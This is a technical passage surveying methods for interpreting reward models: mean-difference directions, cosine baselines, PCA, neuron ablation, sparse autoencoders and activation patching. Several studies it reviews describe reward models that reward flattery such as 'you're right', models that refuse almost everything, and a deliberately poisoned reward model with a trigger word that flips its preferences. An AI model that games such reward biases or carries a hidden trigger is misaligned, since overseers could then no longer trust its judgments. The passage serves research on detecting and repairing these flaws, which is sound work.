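Applied to the discriminant, the conversion gives back the mean difference. If π is the share of examples with the property, then Σ_h = Σ_W + π(1 − π) Δμ Δμᵀ, and so

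Σ_h Σ_W⁻¹ Δμ = (1 + π(1 − π) Δμᵀ Σ_W⁻¹ Δμ) Δμ

The expression in brackets is just a number. In the two-coordinate example with equal groups, Σ_h has the rows (4.25, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.5). Multiplying it by (0.25, 4) gives (2.06, 2.06), which points along (1, 1). According to *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025), this multiplication completely removes the influence of suppressor variables for the unregularised discriminant. It is less reliable for probes in general. *Decoding dynamic brain patterns from evoked responses* (2016) advises caution with patterns from low-accuracy decoders, since their weights are probably poor.

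Researchers should therefore use a discriminant or a probe to detect hedging in new replies, and the mean difference to learn how hedging affects the score. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) give similar advice in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, but add that the examples must control for other factors.

At the last layer, the mean difference has a simple relation to the score:

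w_r · Δμ = (mean score with the property) − (mean score without it)

The dot product is thus a gap that one can compute from the scores alone. The direction is still useful because one can remove it from a hidden state or compare it with other directions.

The reward-head vector is also a filter, because training fits it by logistic regression on pairs of replies. A large weight on a coordinate doesn't show that high-scoring replies have high values there, since the weight may be cancelling unrelated variation in other coordinates.

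### Pairs that differ in more than one way

The mean difference contains everything that differs systematically between the two groups. If hedging shifts the state by p, each extra word shifts it by q, and the hedged replies are k words longer, then

Δμ = p + kq

Adding more pairs of the same kind will make the estimate of this mixture more precise but won't separate its parts. Testing on held-out pairs from the same source won't reveal the problem either, because they contain the same mixture and the direction may still have an excellent AUROC on them.

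Even carefully made pairs can differ in more than the intended property. The opening that Fein and colleagues use for hedging adds seven words and is always in the first person, so their direction may partly represent length, the word "I" or that particular phrase. A language model asked to lengthen a solution may also polish it or introduce an error.

Correctness is an especially serious confound because a good reward model's score should depend on it. Suppose an error lowers a reply's score by 3 points, hedging itself has no effect, and the hedged replies are wrong 20 percentage points more often than the others. The hedged replies will then score 0.6 points lower on average, and the "hedging direction" will appear to lower the score.

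The best remedy is to write pairs in which the confound is not correlated with the labelled property. For hedging, a researcher could give the direct reply a confident opening as long as the hedge, use many different hedges, and include pairs in which the hedged reply is shorter. If the length gap varies from pair to pair, the researcher can also fit the equation above by regression and keep p, the estimated shift at equal length. The regression corrects only for confounds that the researcher has measured.

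Fel and colleagues showed how useful a small set of well-matched pairs can be. They trained a vision model to tell landbirds from waterbirds on 2,066 images in which every landbird had a land background and every waterbird a water background, so either the bird or the background predicted the label. They then placed 64 birds on both backgrounds and computed the mean difference between the two versions. Penalising the model during training for relying on this direction raised its accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background from 51.6 percent to between 93 and 97.7 percent. The mean difference also worked better than the probes they tried. Replies are harder to match, because moving a hedge from one text to another is less clean than pasting a bird onto a new background.

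### How to judge a cosine

Researchers often report the cosine between a new direction and w_r or another named direction. Nadaf's toolkit, for example, classifies two directions as aligned if their cosine is above 0.5, orthogonal if between −0.2 and 0.2, and in conflict if below −0.3.

One baseline is the cosine of two random directions, which has a standard deviation of about 0.016 with 4,096 coordinates. (The squared coordinates of a unit vector add up to 1, so they average 1/4,096, and the square root of that is 1/64.) The toolkit would classify a cosine of 0.19 as orthogonal, but 0.19 is 12 standard deviations from zero, so two random directions would almost never have a cosine that large.

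A cosine of 0.34 with w_r is far from chance, at about 22 standard deviations from zero, but it is still small. Less than 12 percent of the direction's squared length lies along w_r (0.34² ≈ 0.116). As many as eight mutually perpendicular directions could each have a cosine of 0.34 with w_r, so an overlap of this size doesn't mean that a direction is the only reason for high scores.

Random directions are also too easy a baseline. Hidden states typically vary much more along some directions than others, so the mean differences between unrelated sets of texts may overlap just because they lie in the same small part of the space. If the states varied equally along 100 dimensions and not at all along the others, the typical cosine between unrelated differences would be 0.1 rather than 0.016. A better baseline is the range of cosines obtained by repeatedly swapping the labels at random within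 pairs and recomputing the direction. Directions for irrelevant properties, such as whether a reply mentions animals, are another useful comparison.

### MRMBench

Huo and colleagues' classifiers for six properties are part of MRMBench, a benchmark they released in November 2025 for comparing reward models. The harmlessness labels come from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of replies rated for harm. The labels for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity come from HelpSteer. The researchers fit each classifier to about 10,000 to 15,000 labelled replies and test it on about 1,000 others. The benchmark's Easy version has two labels per property, such as "harmful" and "harmless", and the Hard version has three.

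Huo and colleagues tested 35 open-weight models, including some language models without preference training. No reward model did best on every property. The highest average was 80.6 percent on the Easy version and 68.9 percent on the Hard version.

These averages are hard to interpret without knowing the accuracy of always guessing the more common label. The table shows Easy accuracy, in percent, for three reward models and one language model.

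| Property | Reward model from Gemma 2B | Reward model from OpenLLaMA 3B | Reward model from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.5 | 54.5 | 90.9 | 80.4 |
| Helpfulness | 71.7 | 71.7 | 71.1 | 66.3 |
| Correctness | 74.5 | 74.5 | 72.6 | 69.4 |
| Coherence | 72.5 | 72.7 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| Complexity | 90.9 | 91.1 | 91.1 | 89.1 |
| Verbosity | 82.2 | 82.2 | 82.2 | 79.1 |
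| Average | 74.4 | 74.5 | 79.6 | 75.2 |

The two small reward models come from different language models, yet their results differ by at most 0.2 points on any property, most likely because their classifiers gave the same label to nearly every reply. The training data for complexity fit this explanation, since they contain 12,016 "basic" replies and only 1,859 "expert" ones. The verbosity results also fit, since seven models scored exactly 82.2 percent and none scored higher.

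If this is right, constant guessing scores about 74.4 percent on average, and the Llama-based reward model's lead over it comes entirely from harmlessness. On the other five properties, the reward model scores from 2.7 points below constant guessing to 0.2 points above it, and the underlying language model scores below constant guessing on all five. The hidden states may still contain information about these properties, because a classifier can be less accurate than a constant guess and still rank replies better than chance. Accuracy on such uneven labels can't show whether they do, so AUROC would have been a better measure.

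Huo and colleagues have stronger evidence that the Hard version is useful. They trained ten reward models on 50,000 to 400,000 comparisons each, starting from two Llama models, and used each to train the same policy by reinforcement learning. For each property, the classifier's accuracy correlated with the policy's win rate on that property at more than 0.8. Average accuracy correlated with the overall win rate at 0.89, compared with 0.34 for accuracy on RewardBench and 0.78 for RM-Bench, another test with paired replies. However, the ten reward models differed only in base model and amount of training data. More data may have separately made the properties easier to read and improved the scores, so the correlation doesn't show that the scores depend on these properties.

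### Four tests of a name

If a researcher calls a direction "hedging", the name implies predictions about new cases, and those predictions can fail in at least four ways.

The direction should separate held-out cases, preferably with different prompts, hedges and authors from the original examples. Sadeghi and Becker note that truthfulness probes fitted to one dataset can generalise poorly to others. The result should also be compared with simple alternatives, such as always guessing the most common label or counting the words in the reply.

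A hedging direction should give low readings on near misses, which are texts that resemble hedging replies but don't hedge. A reply might quote a character who is unsure of something, explain what "perhaps" means, or be long and entirely confident. High readings on the quotation and the explanation would suggest that the direction represents hedging words, and a high reading on the long reply would suggest that it represents length. Most sets of labelled examples contain few such cases. Multi-Head ProbeRM's compliance output did poorly on a similar test, falling further when an edit damaged clarity than when one damaged compliance.

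The direction should predict the effect of interventions. If w_r · Δμ is −0.5, hedging an otherwise unchanged reply should lower its score by about half a point. Editing the text can test the direction's name, but adding Δμ to the last layer's hidden state can't, because that changes the score by exactly −0.5 whatever the direction represents. At earlier layers, adding the direction is also informative. Nadaf's toolkit adds increasing multiples of a direction to the residual stream and records the score at each step. If the direction affects the score, we would expect the score to rise or fall steadily, and by more than it does for random directions of the same length.

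Finally, the reading should predict scores on new text. Among ordinary replies to the same prompt that are equally long and correct, those with higher hedging readings should score lower. A direction can pass the other three tests and fail this one if ordinary replies hardly differ in how much they hedge. A direction can also predict scores well without affecting them. If people mostly hedge when they are wrong, many low-scoring replies will have high hedging readings, but deleting the hedges won't raise their scores.

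## Directions named after they are found: principal components, neurons and sparse features

A researcher who compares hedged with unhedged replies will learn only about hedging, not whether the reward model also penalises web addresses. Methods that find directions first and name them afterwards can reveal effects the researcher didn't think to test for, but the names depend on which texts or test sets the researcher inspects.

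### Principal components of preference

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, introduced a method called Decomposed Reward Models. It needs ordinary preference pairs but no ratings of separate qualities. For each pair, they take the difference between the two hidden states:

z = h_chosen − h_rejected

They then apply principal component analysis (PCA) to these differences. PCA finds the direction along which the differences vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variance, and so on. These directions are the eigenvectors of the differences' covariance matrix S, so multiplying one by S changes only its length. A state with 4,096 coordinates has 4,096 components, and each component w can serve as a reward head that scores a reply as w · h. PCA doesn't determine the sign of w, so someone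 has to check whether w or −w gives better replies higher scores.

The direction of greatest variation isn't necessarily the one that matters for preference. Suppose the chosen reply is much longer in half of the pairs, much shorter in the other half, and always slightly more accurate. With length as the first coordinate and accuracy as the second, the chosen-minus-rejected differences are (3, 1) and (−3, 1). PCA subtracts their average, (0, 1), leaving only the variation in length. The first component is therefore (1, 0), and scoring along it ranks the chosen reply higher in only half of the pairs. Scoring along (0, 1) ranks the chosen reply higher in every pair, but PCA puts this direction last because the differences don't vary along it.

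Luo and colleagues offer an approximate argument that preference training and PCA lead to similar directions. Training on centred differences, with a penalty λ on the squared length of w, ends where

E[(1 − sigmoid(w · z)) z] = 2λw

For small w · z, they replace 1 − sigmoid(w · z) with 1/2 + c(w · z). The 1/2 drops out because the differences average zero, which leaves cSw = 2λw, so w has to be an eigenvector of S. But 1 − sigmoid falls as w · z rises, so c is −1/4. Since λ is positive and variances can't be negative, the only solution is w = 0. Centring has removed the preference signal, as it did in the example. If one keeps the average difference z̄, the same approximation gives

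w ∝ (S + 8λI)⁻¹ z̄

This is a regularised discriminant, like the ones fitted to labelled examples, and not a principal component.

The components still worked well. Luo and colleagues applied PCA to 550,000 pairs, using the hidden states of two reward models built from Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B. In both, the first component alone was about as accurate on RewardBench as a head trained on the same pairs (73.5 against 73.3 percent, and 86.9 against 86.2). A plausible reason is that both backbones had already been through preference training, which may have stretched their hidden states along the direction the original head rewarded.

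To interpret the other components, Luo and colleagues looked for the benchmark category on which each of the top 100 did best. In the Gemma model, component 9 identified the funnier reply in 96.4 percent of pairs, compared with 69.0 percent for the trained head. Component 12 was best for storytelling and for linguistic creativity. Picking the best of 100 components inflates these figures. Each category had only about 80 examples, so the best of 100 random guessers would get about 64 percent right, but luck can't explain 96.4 percent. Whether component 9 should be called "humour" is less clear, because it also tied for best on user-friendliness. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine the components by hand.

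They also combined the components to fit a new user's preferences, giving more weight to those that better predicted a few labelled pairs (5 or 15 per category). The table gives accuracy in percent. For the random heads, it shows the better result from two ways of drawing them.

| Backbone and test | Trained head | 100 random heads | 100 components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, five personal preferences | 71.4 | 84.8 | 90.0 |
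| Gemma 2B, RewardBench | 73.3 | 78.7 | 81.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, five personal preferences | 84.4 | 87.5 | 93.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, RewardBench | 87.1 | 86.8 | 88.5 |

The components outperformed random heads every time, but in the Gemma model random heads achieved about 70 percent of the gain. Much of the benefit there came from having many heads and a few examples to weight them with. High accuracy after such reweighting is therefore weak evidence that the individual components mean anything.

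### Neurons as directions

Principal components mix all the coordinates of a state. A simpler approach is to read one coordinate at a time. This makes little sense in the residual stream, which one can rotate without changing the model's behaviour. But neurons are usually coordinates inside an MLP sublayer, where a nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately. Rotating these coordinates would change the model's behaviour, so a single one is more likely to represent something.

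Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, looked for neurons tied to helpfulness and harmlessness. They used HH-RLHF, a preference dataset from Anthropic with a separate part for each goal. They trained a helpful, a harmless and a mixed reward model from each of six small language models in the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families, using three random seeds for each, which gave 54 reward models in all.

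They called a neuron helpful if its average activation on the helpfulness data was in the top 10 percent for the helpful model, and identified harmless neurons in the same way. This criterion is loose because the procedure does not compare helpful replies with unhelpful ones, so a neuron that is active on nearly all text would count as both helpful and harmless.

Tanwar and Atanasova then ablated the selected neurons (set their activations to zero) and tested the models again. In the harmless models, accuracy fell by about 12 points on harmlessness tasks and rose slightly on helpfulness tasks. In the helpful models, it fell by about 7 points on helpfulness tasks and rose by about 5 on harmlessness tasks. They conclude that each group of neurons promotes one goal and often suppresses the other.

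Results on XSTest, a set of prompts that test for excessive caution, suggest a simpler explanation. The table shows how often the models preferred the right reply.

| Model | Right reply | Before ablation | After ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Refusal | 98.7% | 71.2% |
| Harmless | Answer | 5.8% | 32.8% |
| Helpful | Refusal | 11.5% | 27.5% |
| Helpful | Answer | 91.4% | 70.1% |

All four figures move towards 50 percent, the accuracy of random guessing. The harmless models preferred refusals almost regardless of the prompt, so any damage that made their scores less reliable would improve their results on prompts that should be answered. Tanwar and Atanasova also report that ablation pushed scores closer to zero for both chosen and rejected replies. Ablating random neurons had less effect, but random neurons are also less active, so zeroing them does less damage. The neurons clearly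 affect the score, but it is much less certain that they represent harmlessness.

The two lists overlapped by about 50 percent, measured as neurons on both lists divided by neurons on either. Two random samples, each a tenth of the network's neurons, would overlap by about 5 percent. Tanwar and Atanasova used a stricter baseline, which draws the same share of neurons from each layer as the real lists do, and got 30 percent. The selected neurons must therefore be concentrated in certain layers, which accounts for much of the overlap but not all of it.

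In the mixed models, ablating the shared neurons lowered accuracy by 10.0 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks. Ablating the neurons on only one list never lowered it by more than 1.2 points. To find out what the shared neurons carry, Tanwar and Atanasova used activation patching, which replaces a component's output with its output from another run. They copied the shared neurons' activations into the mixed model, once from the helpful model and once from the harmless model. Each task scored +1 if the two patches had effects in the same direction and −1 if the effects were in opposite directions. The average score was −0.50 on harmlessness tasks, compared with 0.38 for random neurons, and −0.04 on helpfulness tasks, compared with 0.09 for random neurons.

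The safety results are good evidence that training on different goals gave the same neurons conflicting roles, though the conflict barely appears on helpfulness tasks. Either way, "helpfulness neuron" is a poor name for a coordinate that the harmless model uses just as heavily.

### Sparse autoencoders

A neuron may respond to several unrelated things, in part because a model represents more properties than it has neurons. Sparse autoencoders drop the restriction to existing coordinates. They learn a large set of directions d_1, …, d_M, typically several times as many as the state has coordinates, and approximate each state as a sum of a few of them:

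h ≈ Σ f_i d_i + c

Here c is a constant vector, and f_i is the activation of feature i, which is never negative and is zero for most features on any one token. An encoder computes the activations from h. In its basic form,

f_i = max(0, e_i · h + a_i)

where the vector e_i and the number a_i are specific to the feature. Training minimises the squared error of the approximation plus a penalty on the sum of the activations. In the TopK version, the encoder instead keeps only the k largest activations and sets the others to zero.

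Each feature has a vector e_i that detects it and a vector d_i that it adds to the state. These correspond to the filter and the pattern of a linear probe. They may point in different directions, so a reading along d_i is not the same as f_i.

At the last layer, the features divide up the score. Leaving the final normalisation aside,

score = Σ f_i (w_r · d_i) + w_r · c + w_r · (error) + b

where the error is the part of h that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Take w_r = (1, −2) and a state in which two features are active: one with direction (1, 0) and activation 1, the other with direction (0.6, 0.8) and activation 2. Their dot products with w_r are 1 and −1, so they contribute 1 and −2. The state itself is (2.2, 1.6), and w_r gives it the same total of −1.

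Nadaf's toolkit computes w_r · d_i for every feature without running the reward model again. A feature with a large value isn't necessarily important, because its contribution also depends on how strongly and how often it is active. A feature's contribution to the difference in reward between two replies is w_r · d_i multiplied by the difference in its activation, f_i.

At earlier layers, the rest of the network comes between the feature and the score. Researchers can remove the feature by subtracting f_i d_i from the state, run the remaining layers and measure the change in score. With tens of thousands of features this is slow, so they often estimate the change from the gradient g, which gives the rate at which the score changes with each coordinate of h:

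change in score ≈ −f_i (g · d_i)

The estimate is exact at the last layer, where g is w_r, but it can be very inaccurate at other layers. Suppose a feature adds its activation to the score, up to a maximum of 1, and its activation is 3. A small change in the activation doesn't affect the score, so the gradient is zero, although removing the feature would lower the score by 1. Averaging the gradient at several activations between 3 and 0 gives a better estimate. At 3, 2.25, 1.5 and 0.75, the gradients are 0, 0, 0 and 1. Their average is 0.25, and multiplying it by the change in activation, −3, gives an estimate of −0.75.

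### The GPT-J study

In an early demonstration, *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* (Riggs and Brinkmann, 2024) trained six sparse autoencoders on a reward model built from GPT-J, a language model with about six billion parameters. Each autoencoder had 32,000 features and covered a different layer between layer 2 and layer 20. Riggs and Brinkmann took the 2,000 pairs with the largest score gaps from HH-RLHF. They estimated every feature's effect from gradients averaged over four steps, kept the 300 features with the largest estimates and ablated those one by one. Ablating all 32,000 would have taken about 100 times as much computation.

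One feature was active on replies containing "I don't know". Removing it raised the score of one chosen reply from 4.79 to 6.02 and had no effect on the rejected reply, where the feature was inactive. Other features responded to parts of web addresses, which lowered the score so much that a made-up address scored below an irrelevant fact about Paris. The researchers also found features for "you're right" and for admitting a mistake. Adding such an admission to a correct answer raised its score considerably.

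Riggs and Brinkmann tested their interpretations by writing new prompts and replies, which gives stronger evidence than listing texts with high activations. The features explained only part of the inflated scores. Ablating three features for "you're right" and similar phrases lowered the scores, but not to their original level, and ablating the top five features for web addresses did not fully restore the original scores either. Riggs and Brinkmann never found a prompt that changed the score as expected for features active on film titles and famous names. The autoencoders for later layers reconstructed the states less accurately and were harder to interpret.

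A commenter on the study traced some of these preferences to the training data. When only one reply in a pair contained "https://", that reply was rejected 940 times and chosen 199 times. For "I don't know", the counts were 230 and 165. A crude penalty for web addresses would therefore favor the chosen reply in 83 percent of those pairs, and a penalty for "I don't know" would do so in 58 percent.

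Another commenter asked whether the autoencoders were necessary, since one could read high-scoring replies, notice that many say "thank you", and add it to other replies to see if their scores rise. The commenter believed that AI companies already find biases this way, including the preference for long answers. Riggs and Brinkmann replied that they had low expectations of finding all of a model's biases with their current method, but saw more promise in explaining why a particular reply scores too well. Shortening a reply to test for length bias may also delete punctuation that the model rewards, and the features can reveal such side effects.

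The reply is reasonable, but it justifies using features to check edits, not to discover biases. The study did not compare using features with reading scored examples, so it gives no reason to think that a reader would have missed the web addresses or the apologies.

### SAFER, SARM and SparseRM

Three later projects used sparse features in quite different ways.

| | SAFER | SARM | SparseRM |
|---|---|---|---|
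| Source of the features | Reward models trained on safety data | Middle layer of Llama 3 language models | Middle or later layer of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 language models |
| Selection and naming | Contrast between chosen and rejected replies, then ratings by GPT-4o | GPT-4o describes texts that activate each feature | How much more often chosen or rejected replies activate each feature |
| Intervention | Flipping or removing training pairs | Rescaling one feature's weight | None on individual features |

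Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, a paper first released in 2025, trained reward models with one and three billion parameters on about 102,000 safety-related pairs. They then trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on the states three quarters of the way through each model. To find features related to safety, they added up each feature's activations over all chosen replies (F⁺) and all rejected ones (F⁻) and computed

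s = (F⁺ − F⁻) / (F⁺ + F⁻ + C)

where C is the average of F⁺ + F⁻ over all features and prevents rarely active ones from getting extreme values. GPT-4o rated the features with the largest positive or negative s for relevance to safety. The 32 features with the top rating then served to rank the training pairs by how clearly the chosen reply was the safer one.

Flipping the labels of the top 5 percent of pairs and retraining lowered the smaller model's safety accuracy on RewardBench from 92.3 to 71.8 percent. Its accuracy on ordinary chat rose slightly, from 89.4 to 91.3 percent. When Shi and colleagues instead chose the pairs with the reward model's own scores, safety accuracy fell less, to 77.7 percent, but chat accuracy fell to 57.5 percent. Removing the bottom 4 percent of pairs raised safety accuracy to 94.2 percent, compared with 93.0 percent for random removal.

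The features evidently work well for finding the pairs from which a reward model learns about safety. But Shi and colleagues changed the training data and not the activations, so their results don't show that the original model's score depends on the features. A feature that accompanies refusals without affecting the score would find the same pairs.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, avoided this uncertainty by building the features into the reward model, which they call SARM. They trained an autoencoder on the middle layer of a language model, discarded all later layers, and put a linear head directly on the feature activations:

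score = Σ f_i w_i

Preference training updated the head and the layers below the encoder but left the encoder fixed. The score is exactly the sum of the active features' contributions, so there is no reconstruction error and each active feature's share is known. One feature that GPT-4o described in terms of harmful advice has a negative weight, and one for calculations and programming has a positive weight.

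To demonstrate control, Zhang and colleagues multiplied the weight of one safety feature by a constant. Scores for chosen replies to safety prompts rose, while other scores hardly changed. Part of this result follows from the arithmetic, since changing w_i can only affect replies on which feature i is active. The experiment also shows that the feature was active mainly on the intended replies.

The design did not reduce the model's accuracy. The 4.3-billion-parameter version scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for an eight-billion-parameter Skywork model. The score fell to 68.4 with a randomly initialised encoder of the same size, so the pretrained features helped.

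In *SparseRM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) used ordinary chat models instead of a trained reward model. They read the models' states through publicly available autoencoders and compared how often each feature was active on preferred and on rejected replies. They kept the 128 features most strongly associated with preferred replies and the 128 most strongly associated with rejected ones, then took the dot product of the state with each of these 256 features' directions. A small neural network turned these readings into a score. The table shows its accuracy in percent on three datasets, with Gemma 2 9B as the chat model.

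| Input to the small network | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature activations | 92.4 | 88.4 | 91.4 |
| Readings along random directions | 93.0 | 88.0 | 90.7 |
| Readings along the selected directions | 94.4 | 90.2 | 93.6 |
| The whole hidden state | 94.7 | 90.3 | 93.6 |

Random directions came within 3 points of the selected ones. A few hundred readings of almost any kind seem to preserve most of the information a network needs to predict these preferences, so good accuracy is weak evidence that the selected features are the right ones. Liu and colleagues did find a small advantage over the whole hidden state when they used the scores to filter training data for a policy, with 79.9 against 78.7 percent on SafeRLHF and smaller differences on the other two. The features also come from a chat model, so they show that its states contain information about preferences,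 but they are not evidence of what any trained reward model uses.

### Removing format features

The most direct test is to remove a named feature from a trained reward model and see if the score changes as the name implies. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this for formatting in *SteerRM*. They had a language model write 500 replies in Markdown, a notation for headings, lists and bold text, along with plain versions in the same words. They looked for features that were consistently more active on the Markdown version, set the top ten to zero, and scored replies with six reward models based on Llama 3.1 8B.

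The test set, RM-Bench, has a Hard part, in which the wrong reply has better formatting, and an Easy part, in which the correct reply does. Accuracy rose by 7.3 points on the Hard part and fell by 5.1 on the Easy part. It fell by only 1.0 when both replies had the same formatting. These changes fit the idea that the features represent formatting and the models reward it. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because removing the bias also removed a shortcut that often gave the right answer.

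Sun and colleagues subtracted the mean difference between Markdown and plain states from every state, and overall accuracy fell to between 48 and 60 percent. They argue from this that sparse features are essential, but the test was unfair to the mean difference because the same vector was also subtracted from the states of plain replies, which had no formatting to remove. At the last layer, this wouldn't change the gap between two replies. At earlier layers, it produces states the model was never trained on, and one Skywork model ended up strongly biased toward plain text. Removing only the part of each state that lies along the direction would have been a better comparison.

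This study used autoencoders trained on the base language model, not on the reward models. They reconstructed reward-model states accurately up to layer 9, but the errors grew by orders of magnitude after that. Sun and colleagues therefore searched only layers 0 to 9 and found most format features in layers 1 to 3. Finding features that a reward model forms in its later layers would require an autoencoder trained on that model.

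Ten features from one Skywork model also worked on five other models, though unevenly. In one Tulu-family model, they raised accuracy on the Hard part by 28.4 points but lowered it on the Easy part from 91.9 to 54.2 percent. So a feature can keep its meaning across related models even when its importance to the score changes.

### Features that shift when the wording changes

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) defines a feature by how it behaves rather than by what it is about. The paper starts from pairs of replies that a reward model ranks correctly and alters them until the ranking flips. One method has GPT-4o rephrase the words the score is most sensitive to. Another adds a warning to the better reply and a reassurance to the worse one. A third inserts a trigger word into the prompt of a model deliberately trained to respond to it.

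For each feature, the paper takes the absolute difference in average activation between the two replies. It calls the feature unstable if the alterations shift this difference, on average, by more than a chosen threshold. The definition doesn't involve the score, so an unstable feature may accompany a flipped preference without causing it.

A small classifier distinguished altered pairs from the originals much more accurately with sparse features than with raw hidden states. For rephrased replies from HH-RLHF, scored by an eight-billion-parameter Skywork model, accuracy was 94.6 percent with features and 50.9 percent with raw states. The raw states must contain some of the relevant information, because the encoder computes the features from them. The difference probably arises because the classifier's inputs are averaged over all tokens. The encoder applies its threshold to each token before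 averaging, so a feature active on just a few words can still stand out in the average.

The paper then tests two remedies. The first suppresses the features whose activation rises most after the alterations. The second leaves the state unchanged and adds a learned correction to the score, computed from all the features. The table shows results for HH-RLHF pairs in percent. Before any remedy, the models ranked every original pair correctly and every altered pair wrongly, because the researchers selected only pairs that met both conditions.

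| Model and alteration | Suppression: altered pairs corrected | Suppression: original pairs still correct | Correction: altered pairs corrected | Correction: original pairs still correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 8B, rephrasing | 29.5 | 85.8 | 20.5 | 93.8 |
| Skywork 8B, added phrases | 25.2 | 83.9 | 81.3 | 96.1 |
| Skywork 4B, rephrasing | 44.0 | 76.8 | 33.3 | 93.5 |
| Poisoned 7B, trigger word | 95.1 | 95.6 | 21.3 | 97.7 |

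Suppression worked very well against the trigger word, which suggests that a few features produce its effect. Against rephrasing, it fixed fewer than half of the pairs and broke many that were right. It also lowered the 4B model's accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 83.0 to 59.6 percent, so the model must have needed the suppressed features for other judgments. The learned correction did much less harm, but it is in effect a second reward head, and its success doesn't show that the unstable features caused the errors.

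One of the added phrases is a warning that the reply may be harmful or misleading. A reader could reasonably mark a reply down for that, but the paper treats the added phrases as leaving the meaning unchanged.

### When the name doesn't fit

A language model's description of a feature can sound right but be wrong. In Sun and colleagues' study, GPT-4o-mini described one feature as responding to passages that highlight the key attributes of something. The examples were about a payments app and houses for sale, and they shared the pair of asterisks that marks bold text in Markdown. Someone relying on the description would have expected the feature to respond to a sales pitch without bold text too.

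GPT-4o described the top-ranked feature in SAFER as content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material, but the feature's s is 0.59, so it is more active on the chosen replies, which are supposed to be the safe ones. The feature may respond to harm as a subject, including in replies that refuse to help. SARM's "ethical considerations" feature is active on advice about sensitive information but also on a routine offer to answer further questions.

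Training a second autoencoder on the same states may not produce the same features. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compared autoencoders that differed only in their random seed and found that most features recurred, but a sizeable minority did not. (The paper calls these "unstable", meaning that they change with the seed, not with the wording of the text.) Even features that appeared with only one seed could be given plausible descriptions, so a convincing name doesn't guarantee that a feature reflects the model rather than a particular training run of the autoencoder. Retraining with another seed is a simple check, separate from the tests for directions found from labelled examples.

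Using rewards to choose the training texts can also mislead if high- and low-reward texts differ in form. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) trained an autoencoder on the hidden states of a policy, not a reward model, using continuations of its reasoning that had earned high or low rewards. The features separated the two groups well, with a silhouette score of 0.79, where 1 is perfect separation. An autoencoder trained without reward information scored 0.01. But most of the separation reflected whether the text had the form of a completed solution. Only two of the distinguishing features were readable, one for symbolic mathematics and one for procedural and evaluative language.

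## Reading a direction and changing the score

To find out whether a reward model uses a direction, researchers change the hidden state, run the remaining layers and compare the new score with the old one. At an early layer, they have to run the experiment to learn the result, which can be hard to interpret, but at the last layer they can calculate it in advance.

### Four interventions

Activation patching copies a component's output from one run of the model into another. Nadaf's toolkit does this between runs on the preferred and rejected replies of a preference pair. Copying an activation from the rejected reply's run into the preferred reply's run ("noising") tests whether the component's original output was necessary for the high score. Copying in the other direction ("denoising") tests whether the preferred reply's activation is sufficient to raise the rejected reply's score.

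What a patch tests depends on how the two inputs differ. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, uses two kinds of altered prompt to test different things, one with a different letter on the correct answer and one with different content. Two replies from an ordinary preference dataset differ in length, tone, facts and much else, so a patch between them can show that a component matters, but not which property it carries. A better patch for studying hedging would be between "It is definitely Paris" and "It is possibly Paris".

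Ablation usually sets a component's output to zero. It needs no second text, but the later layers may never have received a zero there during training, so part of the effect may come from the unfamiliar input. Replacing the output with its average over many replies is a milder change.

Steering and projection removal act on a direction v of length 1 instead of a whole component. Steering adds a multiple of it to the state:

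h′ = h + αv

Projection removal subtracts whatever part of the state lies along it, so that every reply then has a reading of zero:

h′ = h − (h · v) v

Steering shifts every reply's hidden state by the same amount. It can show that the score responds to the direction even if ordinary replies hardly differ along it. Projection removal changes each hidden state in proportion to its reading, so it shows how much the differences between actual replies' scores depend on the direction.

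All four interventions can produce states that no real text would produce, so they need controls. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) patched three small language models and used two controls. The first replaced an activation with itself, which should change nothing, so any change reveals a bug. The second added a random vector of the same length as the real change, to show how much any disturbance of that size moves the output. The study also chose its layers on 128 calibration questions and tested them on 512 others, to avoid picking layers that happened to look best on the test questions.

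In one of its models, Gemma-4-E4B, an intervention can fail regardless of what information the state contains. The last 18 of the model's 42 layers reuse attention keys and values (the vectors that carry information between tokens) from earlier layers. From layer 23 on, nothing uses the states of tokens before the last one, so patching those states has no effect.

*From Approximation to Emergence* recommends checking that patching a component restores the behaviour, that ablating it destroys the behaviour, and that both effects appear on new examples. Even if all three hold, the patch may have carried over a correlated property along with the intended one.

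### Two identities at the last layer

Let h be the state that the reward head receives. Steering it gives

w_r · (h + αv) + b = score + α (w_r · v)

Steering at the last layer changes the score by exactly α(w_r · v). This change is the same for every reply, so it never alters which of two replies scores higher.

Removing v from the state gives

w_r · (h − (h · v) v) + b = (w_r − (w_r · v) v) · h + b

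The right-hand side is the score of the original state under an edited head, so removing v from every hidden state gives the same scores as removing it once from w_r. The method is attractive as a repair because it needs no retraining. Fein and colleagues propose a simple correction that also works after training.

The three-coordinate model shows the difference between the two interventions. In that model, h_A = (2, 1, 0), h_B = (1, 1, 3) and w_r = (1, −1, 0). The direction v = (1, 0, 1)/√2 mixes a coordinate the head uses with the hedging coordinate, which has zero weight in the head.

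| | Score of A | Score of B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| After adding v | 1.71 | 0.71 | 1 |
| After removing v | 0 | −2 | 2 |

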